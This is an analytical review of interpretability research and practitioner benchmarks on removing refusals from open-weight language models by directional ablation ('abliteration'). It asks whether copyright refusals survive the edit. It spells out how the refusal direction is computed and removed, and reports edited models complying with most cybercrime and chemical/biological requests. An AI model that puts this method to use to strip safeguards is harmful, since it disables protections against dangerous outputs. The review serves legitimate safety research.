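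The models in these two papers, including Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, are no longer new, and the figures don't carry over to the open-weight models of late 2026. Within the Llama family, newer versions usually memorised more of a given book than older ones of similar size, but that depends on what a developer trains on and how often each text appears.

### Song lyrics

HarmBench includes requests for lyrics as well as books, and the book results can't simply be applied to songs. *Beyond English* (2025) points out that lyrics rhyme and repeat, which may affect how models memorise them, and that fans share them widely online, which makes them more likely to end up in training data. A hit song could therefore be easier to memorise than a page of a little-read novel, while an obscure song might be memorised as little as *Sandman Slim*.

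*Beyond English* also asked models for the lyrics of songs in English, Chinese, French and Korean, giving only the title and singer. The models included the open-weight Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. These requests are much closer to HarmBench's than the ones in the book tests are, and low text overlap is as ambiguous here as it is on HarmBench.

*Measuring Copyright Risks of Large Language Model via Partial Information Probing* (2024) tested models by giving them part of a work and comparing their output with the rest. Every model tested reached the maximum ROUGE-L score of 1 on at least one set of lyrics, so each could reproduce some lyrics exactly. The maximum score doesn't show how many songs a model can reproduce. GPT-4 Turbo, a closed model, did much better than the others.

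Chatbots can recite some songs on request. OpenAI lost the GEMA case in November 2025 (Hallam, 2025, *OpenAI loses song lyrics copyright case in German court*). The court accepted output from simple requests as proof that the model had memorised the songs. The case concerned well-known songs and a closed model, so it doesn't establish the maximum an open-weight model can recite.

A full lyric is also harder to recite than a few lines. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 99% will reproduce a 50-token verse exactly about 60% of the time, but a 400-token lyric less than 2% of the time. HarmBench tolerates small errors, so a recitation can still count if the model returns to the correct lyrics after a wrong word.

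## What does a refusal direction capture, and was it ever tested on copyright?

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reduced refusals of harmful requests in 13 open-weight chat models by directional ablation, which removes the refusal direction from a model's activations. They left copyright requests out of the HarmBench sets they used to choose the direction and to test its removal, so their results can't show whether copyright refusals depend on the same direction.

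### Finding and removing the direction

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, its activations for each token form a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. Researchers can measure how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

Arditi and colleagues recorded each model's activations on 128 harmful requests, such as one for phishing ideas, and 128 harmless ones, such as one for two benefits of going to college. They looked at the tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply, where the model has read the whole request but hasn't yet answered. In symbols, the refusal direction is

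r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Features common to both sets, such as being in English, largely cancel out. Everything that differs on average remains, which can include the topic of crime as well as refusal.

To remove the direction, the researchers scale r to length 1, call the result r̂, and change every activation x to

x' = x − r̂(r̂·x)

The dot product r̂·x measures how far x extends along r̂, and the formula subtracts that amount. In a toy model with two numbers per token, if r̂ = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), then r̂·x = 3 and x' = (0, 4), with the second number unchanged. The researchers did this at every layer and every token, so the model could no longer represent anything along r̂. Editing the parameters to make the same change has the same effect. Practitioners call this way of removing refusals "abliteration".

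Each layer and token position gives its own r. To pick one, the researchers tried the candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They wanted a direction that stopped refusals of harmful requests when removed, caused refusals of harmless ones when added, and otherwise changed the replies very little.

The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a separate benchmark, and ablation made them refuse far fewer. Adding r to the activations made the models refuse even harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

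Ablating the refusal direction doesn't stop every harm refusal. On HarmBench's standard harm requests, it raised compliance from 7% to 79% for Qwen 7B but only from 0% to 4% for Llama 2 70B. Llama's compliance after ablation reached 63% when Arditi and colleagues left out the model's default instructions. Because some harm refusals survive ablation, a copyright refusal that also survives doesn't by itself show that copyright has its own mechanism.

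The modified models did about as well as before on most general tests. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of knowledge, compared with 79.9% for the original model. This makes it less likely that ablation lowers a model's copyright score by damaging its memory. But a model could keep its knowledge of facts and still lose some of its recall of exact wording, which MMLU doesn't test.

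Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for what the vector does. They acknowledge that it may represent something else, such as "harm" or "danger", and the reply about yoga would fit that interpretation. A request for lyrics isn't dangerous, so a direction that represented danger might have little to do with copyright refusals.

### Where copyright dropped out

Arditi and colleagues chose the direction using 32 harmful requests from HarmBench's validation set. They took only "standard" requests, excluding those that need background material or concern copyright. They excluded the same kinds of requests when they tested ablation on 159 HarmBench requests. JailbreakBench, their other test, has ten categories, including malware, fraud and privacy, but none for copyright.

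The exclusion made sense in a study of harm refusals, because a low copyright score after ablation could have meant that the model had memorised the text poorly, not that it was still refusing. Still, the paper's title is broader than its experiments, which show only that one direction controls refusals of harmful requests.

The 128 harmful requests used to compute the averages came from three other collections: AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023 (from a 2023 competition). The paper doesn't mention filtering out copyright requests from these. The five requests it prints as a random sample concern breaking into a building, assault, phishing, a computer virus and cheating in online exams. Some of the others could concern piracy, since it is also illegal.

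A few such requests would hardly change the direction. Each contributes 1/128 of the harmful average, so two piracy requests would make up less than 2% of it. They would also be a poor substitute for recital requests. For practical purposes, the published method finds a direction for harm refusals.

### Must a harm direction miss copyright?

Intuitively, removing a direction computed from harmful requests, such as those about viruses and phishing, should leave copyright refusals unchanged, because those requests have nothing to do with song lyrics.

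Some simple geometry seems to support this. Let c be a vector of length 1 that points from the average harmless request towards the average refused copyright request. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and for vectors of length 1 it equals the dot product. Suppose c has a cosine of 0.3 with r̂. Ablation turns c into c' = c − 0.3r̂, and by Pythagoras its length is

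|c'| = √(1 − 0.3²) = √0.91 ≈ 0.954

About 95% of the vector's length is left. In two dimensions, with r̂ = (1, 0), c would be (0.3, 0.954) and c' would be (0, 0.954).

But refusal depends on how later layers use the vector, not on its length. Suppose the model refuses whenever some score exceeds 0.2. If the score is the vector's component along r̂, ablation cuts it from 0.3 to 0, and the model stops refusing even though the vector keeps 95% of its length. If the score is instead the component along the original c, ablation only lowers it from 1 to 0.91, and the model still refuses. The angle between c and r̂ is the same in both cases, so we can't predict from the angle alone whether copyright refusals will survive.

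The two cases correspond to two ways a model could be organised. In the first, the model recognises requests about weapons, hacking and lyrics differently, but they all activate the same refusal signal. Removing that signal would stop every kind of refusal, even if researchers had found it using harmful requests alone. In the second, copyright refusals have a separate mechanism, so removing the harm signal would leave them in place. Copyright refusals could also depend partly on the shared signal, in which case ablation might stop only the weaker ones.

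Many refusals start with the same words, so a model that can't begin with "I" can't produce "I cannot provide those lyrics" or "I cannot help with hacking". Arditi and colleagues wanted a more abstract feature, so they avoided directions too close to the output, where removing one might only block those first words. Their direction comes from an earlier stage, where the model might still process different kinds of refusal separately.

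### Recognising harm and refusing are separate

A request can trigger a refusal without registering as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last formatting marker before the reply.

They focused on the models' mistakes. When a model answered a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the end of the request, but resembled those for answered requests by the end of the markers. When a model refused a harmless request, its activations resembled those for harmless requests at first and those for refused requests by the end of the markers. Llama 3, for instance, refused to explain how to "strangle options", a term from finance.

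A lyrics request might likewise produce the usual refusal signal without registering as harmful. Arditi and colleagues extracted their refusal direction from the tokens after the request, so it probably reflects this signal more than the earlier recognition of harm.

Zhao and colleagues computed a direction at each of the two places. In Llama 2, the directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. To check that the directions had different effects, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

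The harmfulness direction could also cause refusals. At its most effective, it made Llama 3 refuse 94% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. It was much less effective in the other two models. Zhao and colleagues speculate that models use harmfulness when deciding whether to refuse, but that it isn't always enough to make them refuse. If harmfulness is one input to the decision, copyright could be another.

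Their results by type of risk also suggest that different harms lead to much the same refusal signal. They computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each category in CatQA, a dataset of harmful questions. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories. For the refusal directions, the average was 0.89. Subtracting similar harmless averages from every category probably makes all the directions look more alike than they are, but this should affect both figures.

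If copyright works like other categories of harm, ablation should also stop copyright refusals. But Zhao and colleagues do not include copyright among their categories. The ones they name, such as physical harm and adult content, are familiar safety concerns, and copyright might not follow the same pattern.

It also matters whether researchers remove the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues found that steering Qwen2 against the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence could make it answer "No" to the harm question for every request in that category. Steering against the direction for political campaigning did so for at most 32% of the same requests. A direction that mainly captures one kind of harm may therefore transfer poorly to other requests, while one that captures refusal itself should transfer better. Arditi and colleagues' direction could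 contain some of both harmfulness and refusal.

### More than one direction

Later work also disputes that each model has only one refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by adjusting a vector step by step instead of subtracting averages. They wanted vectors that caused refusals when added and stopped them when removed, without changing replies to harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of such vectors. A cone contains every combination of a few basic directions with no negative weights, so it includes infinitely many refusal directions.

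Wollschläger and colleagues looked for directions whose removal stops refusals, so each one they found seems to be a necessary part of the process. Finding several doesn't mean that models have backup routes to a refusal, because if one route were a backup for another, removing either would leave the model refusing.

They also found that removing one direction can affect another at right angles to it. This can happen because later layers transform activations in complicated ways. Ablating r̂ might therefore still stop copyright refusals even if the copyright vector in the example had a cosine of 0 with it.

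### Refusals that aren't about harm

The most relevant evidence comes from refusals that have little to do with safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports separate directions for 11 types of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six types involve safety or content policy, four involve requests that the model can't properly answer, and one involves harmless requests that look harmful. In Gemma, repeated samples of the same type gave almost identical directions, with average cosines above 0.95. Cosines between types were typically 0.4 to 0.6, so the differences aren't just noise.

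The table shows seven of the types. The cosines are between each type's direction and a general safety direction in Gemma. The other columns give the share of requests that each model still refused after the researchers removed a direction derived from safety requests.

| Type of request | Cosine with safety direction | Still refused, Gemma | Still refused, Llama | Still refused, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
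| Help with crimes | 0.73 | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Professional advice | 0.51 | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| Questions with no definite answer | 0.31 | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Tasks beyond the model's abilities | 0.30 | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Questions that treat the model as human | 0.23 | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Incomplete requests | 0.13 | 34% | 11% | 15% |

Gemma's column is the most reliable because Gemma refused all of these requests before the ablation. Joad and colleagues reused the same requests for Llama and Qwen, which may have been willing to answer some of them even before the ablation. It is also unclear whether the direction they removed is exactly the one used to compute the cosines.

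The direction for tasks beyond the model's abilities has almost the same cosine as the copyright vector in the example. Ablation would leave about 95% of that direction's length, yet Gemma stopped refusing 55% of these requests. The gap is larger for professional advice, where about 86% of the direction's length would remain but only 6% of the refusals did. Many refusals evidently rely on a signal they share with harm refusals, even when their directions look quite different. The remaining refusals suggest that the model also has other mechanisms for refusing.

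A copyright refusal could resemble either group. Like a refusal to give professional advice, it concerns what the model is permitted to do rather than what it can do. This is only an analogy, but if it holds, most copyright refusals should disappear when the refusal direction is removed.

Results also vary between models. In another test, with different requests, Joad and colleagues removed a direction computed from a single safety dataset. This stopped 76% of Qwen's refusals of the four kinds of unanswerable request, but only 25% of Gemma's. A direction learned from harmful requests can therefore stop quite different refusals, but not reliably. Gemma's 25% is well below what one would expect from the table, so results also depend on the choice of direction and test requests.

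An ablation may fail just because the direction was a poor one. Removing Gemma's hate-speech direction stopped fewer than 1% of its refusals, including refusals of other harmful requests, although adding the same direction made the model refuse everything. Before concluding that copyright refusals resist ablation, researchers need to check that removing the same direction stops harm refusals in the same model.

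The wording of a refusal is also weak evidence of a separate mechanism. Adding any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones, but the stated reasons differed. The direction for questions that treat the model as human produced refusals that cited the limits of being an AI, while the direction for crimes mostly produced refusals that cited safety or ethics. A refusal that cites copyright might likewise come from a shared signal, with only the stated reason coming from something specific to copyright.

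Joad and colleagues found a similar division using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many simpler features. Some features appeared in all 11 types of refusal, while others were specific to a topic or refusal style. Even a copyright-specific feature, such as the one described in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, could contribute to the shared signal instead of producing refusals by itself.

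### Which studies included copyright requests?

None of these researchers set out to test copyright refusals, though some of their broader datasets may contain a few copyright requests.

| Study | Sources of harmful or refused requests | Copyright requests |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct, TDC2023, HarmBench, JailbreakBench | Excluded from HarmBench and not a JailbreakBench category; possible in the other three |
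| Zhao and colleagues | AdvBench, JailbreakBench, SORRY-Bench, CatQA | No copyright category named; individual requests possible |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | SALAD-Bench, JailbreakBench | Not a JailbreakBench category; possible in SALAD-Bench |
| Joad and colleagues | WildGuardMix, SORRY-Bench, CoCoNot, XSTest | Not one of the 11 types; possible within the broader ones |

If a large mixed test set included only a few copyright requests, the average result wouldn't show whether a refusal direction captures copyright refusals. Researchers would have to report the results for those requests separately.

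To find out whether copyright refusals have their own direction, researchers would also need a suitable comparison. Subtracting the model's average activations on ordinary harmless requests from its average activations on refused lyrics requests would give a vector that partly represents songs. It would be better to compare requests for protected lyrics that the model refuses with requests for public-domain lyrics that it fulfills, since both sets are about songs.

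## What happens to copyright requests when the refusal direction is removed?

Arditi and colleagues left copyright requests out of their tests, but some practitioners test edited models on all of HarmBench, including its 100 requests for lyrics and book passages. The most detailed results are in *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, published in August 2026 under the name Abliterlitics, an open-source toolkit for analysing such models. On average, the edited versions complied with copyright requests slightly less often than the original model, while compliance with all other requests rose from 9% to 80%.

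Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight model from Google with about 12 billion parameters, can write out its reasoning before answering. Abliterlitics tested the original model, ten versions whose makers had edited the parameters directly to remove refusals, and two small fine-tuned add-ons. Each model responded once to each of HarmBench's 400 text requests.

The results come from one author and have not been peer reviewed. A single judge model, GLM-5.2, classified each reply as compliant or not. To check these labels, Abliterlitics also classified the replies by keyword search, and for some versions the overall compliance rates from the two methods differed by up to 13 percentage points. The reported rates therefore depend on the scoring method, and the comparison doesn't establish that the judge was right.

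The comparison is also not a controlled experiment, because the author picked popular or recent versions whose makers had worked independently. Five of the ten have the pattern of parameter changes expected from removing a single direction. The other five have broader changes, and the maker of one hasn't disclosed the method. The makers may also have used different requests to find their directions.

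### Harm refusals fell, copyright scores barely moved

The table gives compliance rates for the original model and the ten direct edits. The averages were calculated from Abliterlitics' table, and the author does not report them.

| Category | Requests | Original | Edited versions, average | Edited versions, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 56.0% | 50.7% | 24–77% |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 10.4% | 94.2% | 76–100% |
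| Misinformation | 65 | 27.7% | 89.8% | 74–97% |
| Illegal activity | 65 | 4.6% | 68.6% | 18–98% |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 0% | 74.8% | 18–100% |
| Harassment | 25 | 0% | 57.6% | 24–96% |
| Other harmful content | 22 | 0% | 77.7% | 36–95% |

The contrast is clearest with cybercrime, where the original model complied with about one request in ten and the edited versions complied with nearly all of them. On copyright requests, average compliance fell by about five points. The contrast is slightly sharper for the five versions that appear to have had a single direction removed, which averaged 99.1% compliance on cybercrime and 54.8% on copyright, almost the same as the original's 56%.

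The original model failed only 44 copyright requests, so no edit could have raised that score by more than 44 points. That limit can't explain why the average didn't rise at all. The misinformation score also started well above zero, and the edits still raised it by about 62 points.

The edited models also refused many harassment requests. Abliterlitics describes copyright and harassment as the categories that "retain the most resistance" after editing, which is fair given their final compliance rates, which average 50.7% and 57.6%. But the original model complied with none of the harassment requests, so on average the edits reversed more than half of its refusals there, while average compliance with copyright requests did not increase. The individual harassment scores are rough because there were only 25 requests, so each reply changes a score by four percentage points.

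Versions that lost more of their harm refusals didn't comply with more copyright requests. The version that complied with the fewest copyright requests, 24%, complied with 96% of the other 300 requests. The version that kept the most harm refusals complied with 45% of those 300 and 48% of the copyright requests. Across the ten versions, the correlation between the two rates is about −0.07, practically zero.

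This pattern could appear if copyright refusals had their own mechanism, because removing a direction found with harmful requests could then leave them in place. It would also appear if the copyright score mostly measured how well each version of the model could recall the texts.

### Which changes are larger than chance?

A rate based on 100 requests is imprecise. If two models each comply about half the time and their results are independent, the standard error of the difference between their rates is

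√(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) ≈ 0.071

A difference has to be at least about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The original scored 56%. One version scored significantly higher, at 77%, and three scored significantly lower, two at 32% and one at 24%. The other six scored between 48% and 68%, so their differences from the original could be due to chance.

Ten comparisons are more likely to produce a false positive than one, so a threshold of about 20 points is safer, and the four clear changes still exceed it. The average of 50.7% therefore masks large increases and decreases.

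The results aren't really independent, because every version answered the same 100 requests. A paired test makes use of this. It ignores requests on which the original and the edited version got the same verdict and looks only at those where the verdict changed. If b requests changed from failure to compliance and c changed the other way, the test calculates

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance.

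The version that scored 68% complied with 12 more requests than the original. If 14 requests changed to compliance and 2 changed to failure, z is 12/√16 = 3, a clear improvement. If 30 changed to compliance and 18 to failure, z is 12/√48, or about 1.7, which could be chance. Both cases give the same totals, so telling them apart requires the verdicts on individual requests.

For the four large changes, the paired test would give the same result regardless of which individual verdicts changed. In the least favourable case for the version that scored 77%, it would have complied with all 44 requests that the original failed and failed 23 that the original complied with. Even then, z would be 21/√67, or about 2.6.

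The same model can also answer differently from one run to the next. Abliterlitics ran one of the fine-tuned models twice and got the same verdict on 96.5% of requests. Variation of that size would change far too few copyright verdicts to explain a fall from 56% to 24%.

### What the judge counted as a refusal

Abliterlitics' table has only two verdicts, complied and refused, so every failure counts as a refusal. To comply with a copyright request, a model had to produce real lines from the song or book. Under the judge's instructions, an overview of the work counted as a refusal, and so did a "hallucinated-recall loop", in which a model keeps trying to remember the text without producing any of it.

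Abliterlitics, like HarmBench, has a stricter test for compliance with copyright requests than with harmful ones, so a version that had stopped refusing altogether could still have a high "refusal" count on copyright.

The judge's test is looser than HarmBench's MinHash text match, because even a single correct verse contains real lines and could pass. This may help explain the original model's high score. A Qwen chat model six times its size scored only 26% on the text match. Gemma 4 12B is newer and may have memorized more text, but a score of 56% for a model of its size suggests that the judge accepted shorter or less accurate passages.

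The judge read each model's reasoning and final answer. Unless it also had the original works, it could easily have accepted a convincing imitation or rejected genuine lines from an obscure book.

Empty replies are a bigger problem. Sometimes a model reasoned until it reached the length limit without answering. The original model did this on 58 of the 400 requests, and the edited versions did it on between 47 and 126. Abliterlitics reports these counts by model but not by category, so it is unclear how many involved copyright requests.

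| Model | Failed copyright requests | Empty replies to all 400 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 44 | 58 |
| Version that scored 77% | 23 | 86 |
| First version that scored 32% | 68 | 85 |
| Second version that scored 32% | 68 | 126 |
| Version that scored 24% | 76 | 97 |

Empty replies outnumber failed copyright requests in every row and in the other six versions. The published totals are therefore consistent with every copyright failure being an empty reply, which would mean that no model openly refused a copyright request. They are also consistent with all the empty replies coming from harm requests, though neither extreme is likely.

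Models seem likely to get stuck when reciting text, because they can go back repeatedly over a line they have not memorized well. Abliterlitics had presumably seen this happen, since the judge's instructions mention such loops.

Some empty replies counted as compliance. In four versions, empty replies outnumbered refusals. One of these versions had 80 empty replies and 41 refusals, so at least 39 of the empty replies were judged compliant. This is possible because the judge also read the reasoning, where a model might write out the requested material before it ran out of space, leaving the final answer empty.

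### Why did three versions get worse?

If copyright refusals had only survived the edit, the scores would have stayed near 56%. Removing a refusal direction shouldn't make a model refuse more requests for lyrics, so the three large falls are hard to explain by surviving refusals.

The edits may have damaged the models' recall. All three versions scored lower on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, with drops of 4.9, 6.2 and 22.4 percentage points. But two other versions dropped 5.6 and 10.8 points and scored 68% and 52% on copyright, so general damage does not predict the copyright score well.

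The edits may instead have made the models more likely to get stuck while reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the original failed to finish reasoning on 7.6% of problems, compared with 19.6% for the version that scored 24% on copyright and 38.2% for one of the two that scored 32%. When these two edited versions did finish, they were nearly as accurate as the original or slightly better, so the edits seem to have affected their ability to stop more than their ability to calculate. The other version that scored 32% finished almost as often as the original, so something else must explain its lower copyright score.

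Across all ten versions, those with more empty replies on HarmBench tended to have lower copyright scores (r ≈ −0.54). With so few versions, the correlation could be due to chance.

The version whose compliance rose to 77% complied with 21 more copyright requests than the original, so it must have complied with at least 21 of the 44 requests the original failed. If the judge scored those correctly, the original can't have failed them because it hadn't memorized the lyrics, since this kind of edit doesn't add new lyrics. The original may have refused these requests or got stuck on them. If it refused them, the edit removed at least some copyright refusals.

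The average could have stayed the same even if editing removed every refusal, provided the original model refused only works it had never memorised. Suppose it attempted 70 of the 100 recitals, got 56 right and refused the other 30. An edited version that attempted all 100 would still get 56 right. This can't be the full explanation, given the version at 77%, but it may be part of it.

Even if every failure was a real refusal, Gemma 4 12B would be a weak test of whether copyright refusals resist removal, because the original model complied with most of the copyright requests and had relatively few refusals to remove. A better test would start with a model that refuses nearly all such requests and is known to have memorised the works.

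Abliterlitics links to the individual responses, so a better count should be possible without rerunning the models. The count would need to separate open refusals, empty replies, invented text and accurate text for the 100 copyright requests.

### The smaller Gemma model

Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B* seems to contradict these results. It compares a smaller Google model, with about 4.5 billion parameters, to 23 altered versions. In the judge's scoring, one version complied with all 400 HarmBench requests, including all 100 about copyright.

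The unedited E4B already complied with all 100 copyright requests, so the altered version with the perfect score is not evidence against the idea that copyright refusals are hard to remove. That version complied with 277 more requests than the unedited model, all of them harm requests. The altered versions all scored between 97% and 100% on copyright.

Perfect recall of 100 songs and book passages would be very surprising for such a small model, given how little Llama 3.1 8B had memorised of most modern novels. The judge was again GLM-5.2, but Abliterlitics gives no rule for scoring copyright requests in the E4B comparison. The scores suggest that GLM-5.2 accepted attempts at the texts, or at least very loose versions of them.

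The results for the most heavily damaged E4B version also suggest that the judge did not require accurate text. This version lost 11.7 points on MMLU-Pro and 20.9 on GSM8K, yet it still complied with 97% of copyright requests. That much damage would probably have lowered its compliance score if the judge had required accuracy. Among the 12B versions, the one with the largest MMLU-Pro loss scored only 32% on copyright.

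A looser rule may not explain the whole gap between the originals' 100% and 56%. The smaller original produced no empty replies, so these can't have lowered its score. Abliterlitics also ran the E4B tests with thinking mode on, while the main 12B tests used the default. Turning thinking on raised the original 12B's overall compliance from 18.8% to 33.5% by the keyword count. Abliterlitics considers that count unreliable in thinking mode, because it overstated the compliance of thinking models by 16 to 19 points, so it is unclear how much the original's behaviour changed.

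Two of the altered versions in the E4B comparison have identical parameters. Both scored 100% on copyright, but the judge classed 397 replies from one as compliant and 394 from the other. Small differences between versions can evidently come from the testing alone.

Abliterlitics explains the 12B results by saying that the original 12B model refuses requests for lyrics, passages and disinformation less aggressively than the smaller models in the same family. The misinformation scores for E4B support this, since it complied with 13.8% of requests compared with 27.7% for the 12B. But the published copyright scores contradict it, because E4B complied with more of those requests than the 12B did.

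Copyright requests also distort the overall comparison between the two original models. E4B complied with 30.8% of all 400 requests and the 12B with 21.0%, which makes the smaller model look more permissive. Without the copyright requests, the rates were 7.7% for E4B and 9.3% for the 12B, so the apparent difference came from copyright, where the judge may have used different standards.

### Results for Qwen models

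Tests on other model families are harder to compare. In another practitioner's notes on an edited Qwen model, a search for refusal phrases found no refusals left in any harm category. Copyright refusals fell from 97% to 45%, and the practitioner considered most of the remaining ones misclassified.

This model is a better starting point than Gemma 4 12B because its original version appeared to refuse almost every copyright request. After the refusal direction was removed, more than half of those apparent refusals disappeared, even before correcting for misclassified replies. The remaining 45% isn't reliable evidence of strong resistance, because the phrase search also flags songs and novels that happen to contain the phrases. The author checked the flagged replies, but nobody else has confirmed that reading.

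*Abliterlitics Benchmarks 8 Uncensored Qwen 27B Variants Across 167 GPU Hours*, a brief news summary from Daily News, reports that the highest copyright compliance rate among eight edited Qwen versions was 39%. Without the original model's rate, it is impossible to tell whether that was an increase or a decrease.

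## Does any model have a separate internal mechanism for copyright refusal?

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has an internal feature that controls its copyright refusals. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) found it while comparing the model with one from DeepSeek in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. The model stopped refusing requests for lyrics and book passages when they suppressed the feature, and refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright, when they strengthened it.

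This is the best direct evidence that a model can have a mechanism specific to copyright refusal. It doesn't show that this mechanism is separate from harm refusal, because the researchers never tested the feature on harmful requests.

### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder works like a sparse autoencoder, but it breaks the activations of two models at once into simpler features from a single shared list, called a dictionary. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. Jiralerspong and Bricken's Anthropic blog post *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares it to a bilingual dictionary that matches "sun" with "soleil".

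The researchers first run the same text through both models and pair up the activations. The models split text differently, so one might treat "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9". In that case, the researchers pair the activations at the last token of each version, "1989" in one model and "9" in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on 100 million pairs, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations.

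For each pair, the crosscoder calculates one number per feature, the feature's activation, and sets most of these numbers to zero. In this study, about 200 of the 131,072 features stayed active at a time. The crosscoder then tries to rebuild both models' original activations from those few. As *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains, each feature has a single activation but a separate direction in each model. If fᵢ is the activation of feature i, and aᵢ and bᵢ are its directions in models A and B, the rebuilt activations are

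x̂ᴬ = Σ fᵢaᵢ and x̂ᴮ = Σ fᵢbᵢ

Training adjusts the crosscoder to make the total error as small as possible:

|xᴬ − x̂ᴬ|² + |xᴮ − x̂ᴮ|²

In a toy case, models A and B each have two numbers per token, and two features are active. The feature for song lyrics has an activation of 2, with direction (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B. The feature for declining to copy a text has an activation of 3, with direction (0, 1) in A and (0, 0) in B. Multiplying each activation by its direction and adding the results gives rebuilt activations of (2, 3) for A and (0, 2) for B. Both models represent lyrics, though in different directions, and only A uses the feature for declining to copy.

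An ordinary crosscoder rarely produces such a clean zero. A feature that helps to rebuild both models usually reduces the error more than one that helps with only one of them, so training favours shared features. Researchers then have to look for features whose direction is much longer in one model than in the other, using the ratio

R = |a| / (|a| + |b|)

which is 1 for a feature that only A uses and 0.5 for one that both use equally. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained an ordinary crosscoder on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. The 500 features most biased towards Llama had an average R of 0.89, so they still played some part in Qwen.

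Their own version reserves part of the dictionary for each model. For gpt-oss-20b and the DeepSeek model, they reserved 6,554 features each, 5% of the total, and left the other 90% shared. A reserved feature has a direction of zero length in the other model, so the crosscoder can't use it there. In a synthetic test with 2,048 known concepts, this design found more of the 102 concepts that belonged to only one model, but it also generally mislabelled more features as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra mislabelling because they see the method as a first screening before other tests.

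### An unexpected feature

The second model was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its much larger R1. According to Anthropic, it readily tries to produce copyrighted text, while gpt-oss-20b often refuses.

Anthropic's model Claude wrote a short description of each feature from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to tell those passages from random ones. For 5,455 of gpt-oss-20b's reserved features, Claude was right at least 80% of the time. These were too many to study by hand, so Claude flagged the ones that seemed relevant to safety, which left 276. Claude's instructions listed concerns such as discrimination, censorship, violence and medical misinformation, but not copyright.

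Claude described one feature as "Tokens associated with AI responses declining to reproduce copyrighted content", particularly lyrics and creative works. Jiralerspong and Bricken write that they hadn't known about this difference between the models. The finding is more convincing than one from a deliberate search for copyright features because they had no expectation to confirm. But the same procedure could easily have missed other copyright features, because Claude's screening set aside about 95% of the interpretable features reserved for gpt-oss-20b.

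### Turning the feature down

To test whether the feature affects behaviour, Jiralerspong and Bricken steered the model by adding or subtracting the feature's direction at every token. They wrote 30 requests for well-known works, such as the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, a few lines of "Bohemian Rhapsody" and the opening scene of *The Godfather*. Claude rated each reply from 1 to 5 for firmness of refusal and, separately, for coherence.

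Subtracting the direction lowered the refusal ratings, and the model began trying to produce the text. Coherence also fell sharply. Jiralerspong and Bricken plot the average ratings as percentages without listing the figures. On their scale, a rating of 1 becomes 20% and 5 becomes 100%, so a score of 20% means the model didn't hesitate at all, not that it refused one request in five.

When asked for a few lines of Taylor Swift's "Love Story", the unmodified model reasoned that the text was copyrighted, its policy required a refusal and it could offer a summary. With the feature suppressed, it promised lines "from the song itself, not a rewritten version" and produced a verse that Jiralerspong and Bricken call completely hallucinated. The verse opens with what sound like the titles of two much older songs, "The Way You Look Tonight" and "Wouldn't It Be Nice". For *Harry Potter*, the model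 agreed to write an opening paragraph in J.K. Rowling's style but stopped before writing it.

A model can stop refusing and still be unable to recite lyrics, so the user gets incorrect lyrics instead of a refusal. HarmBench's text match would probably mark most of these replies as failures.

The lyrics may have been wrong because the model never memorised them or because the steering damaged its recall. Damage is quite plausible, since the output also lost coherence. In the published examples, Jiralerspong and Bricken subtracted several times the feature's strongest natural activation, which pushes the model well outside its normal range. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues also found in preliminary work (*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*) that features exclusive to one model tend to be active often and to respond to several unrelated things. If the copyright feature is like that,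 suppressing it would disturb much more than copyright refusals.

A public-domain control would help separate the two explanations. Jiralerspong and Bricken didn't include one, though one of their 30 requests asks for the first line of *The Great Gatsby*, which has been in the public domain in the United States since 2021. They give no separate result for that request.

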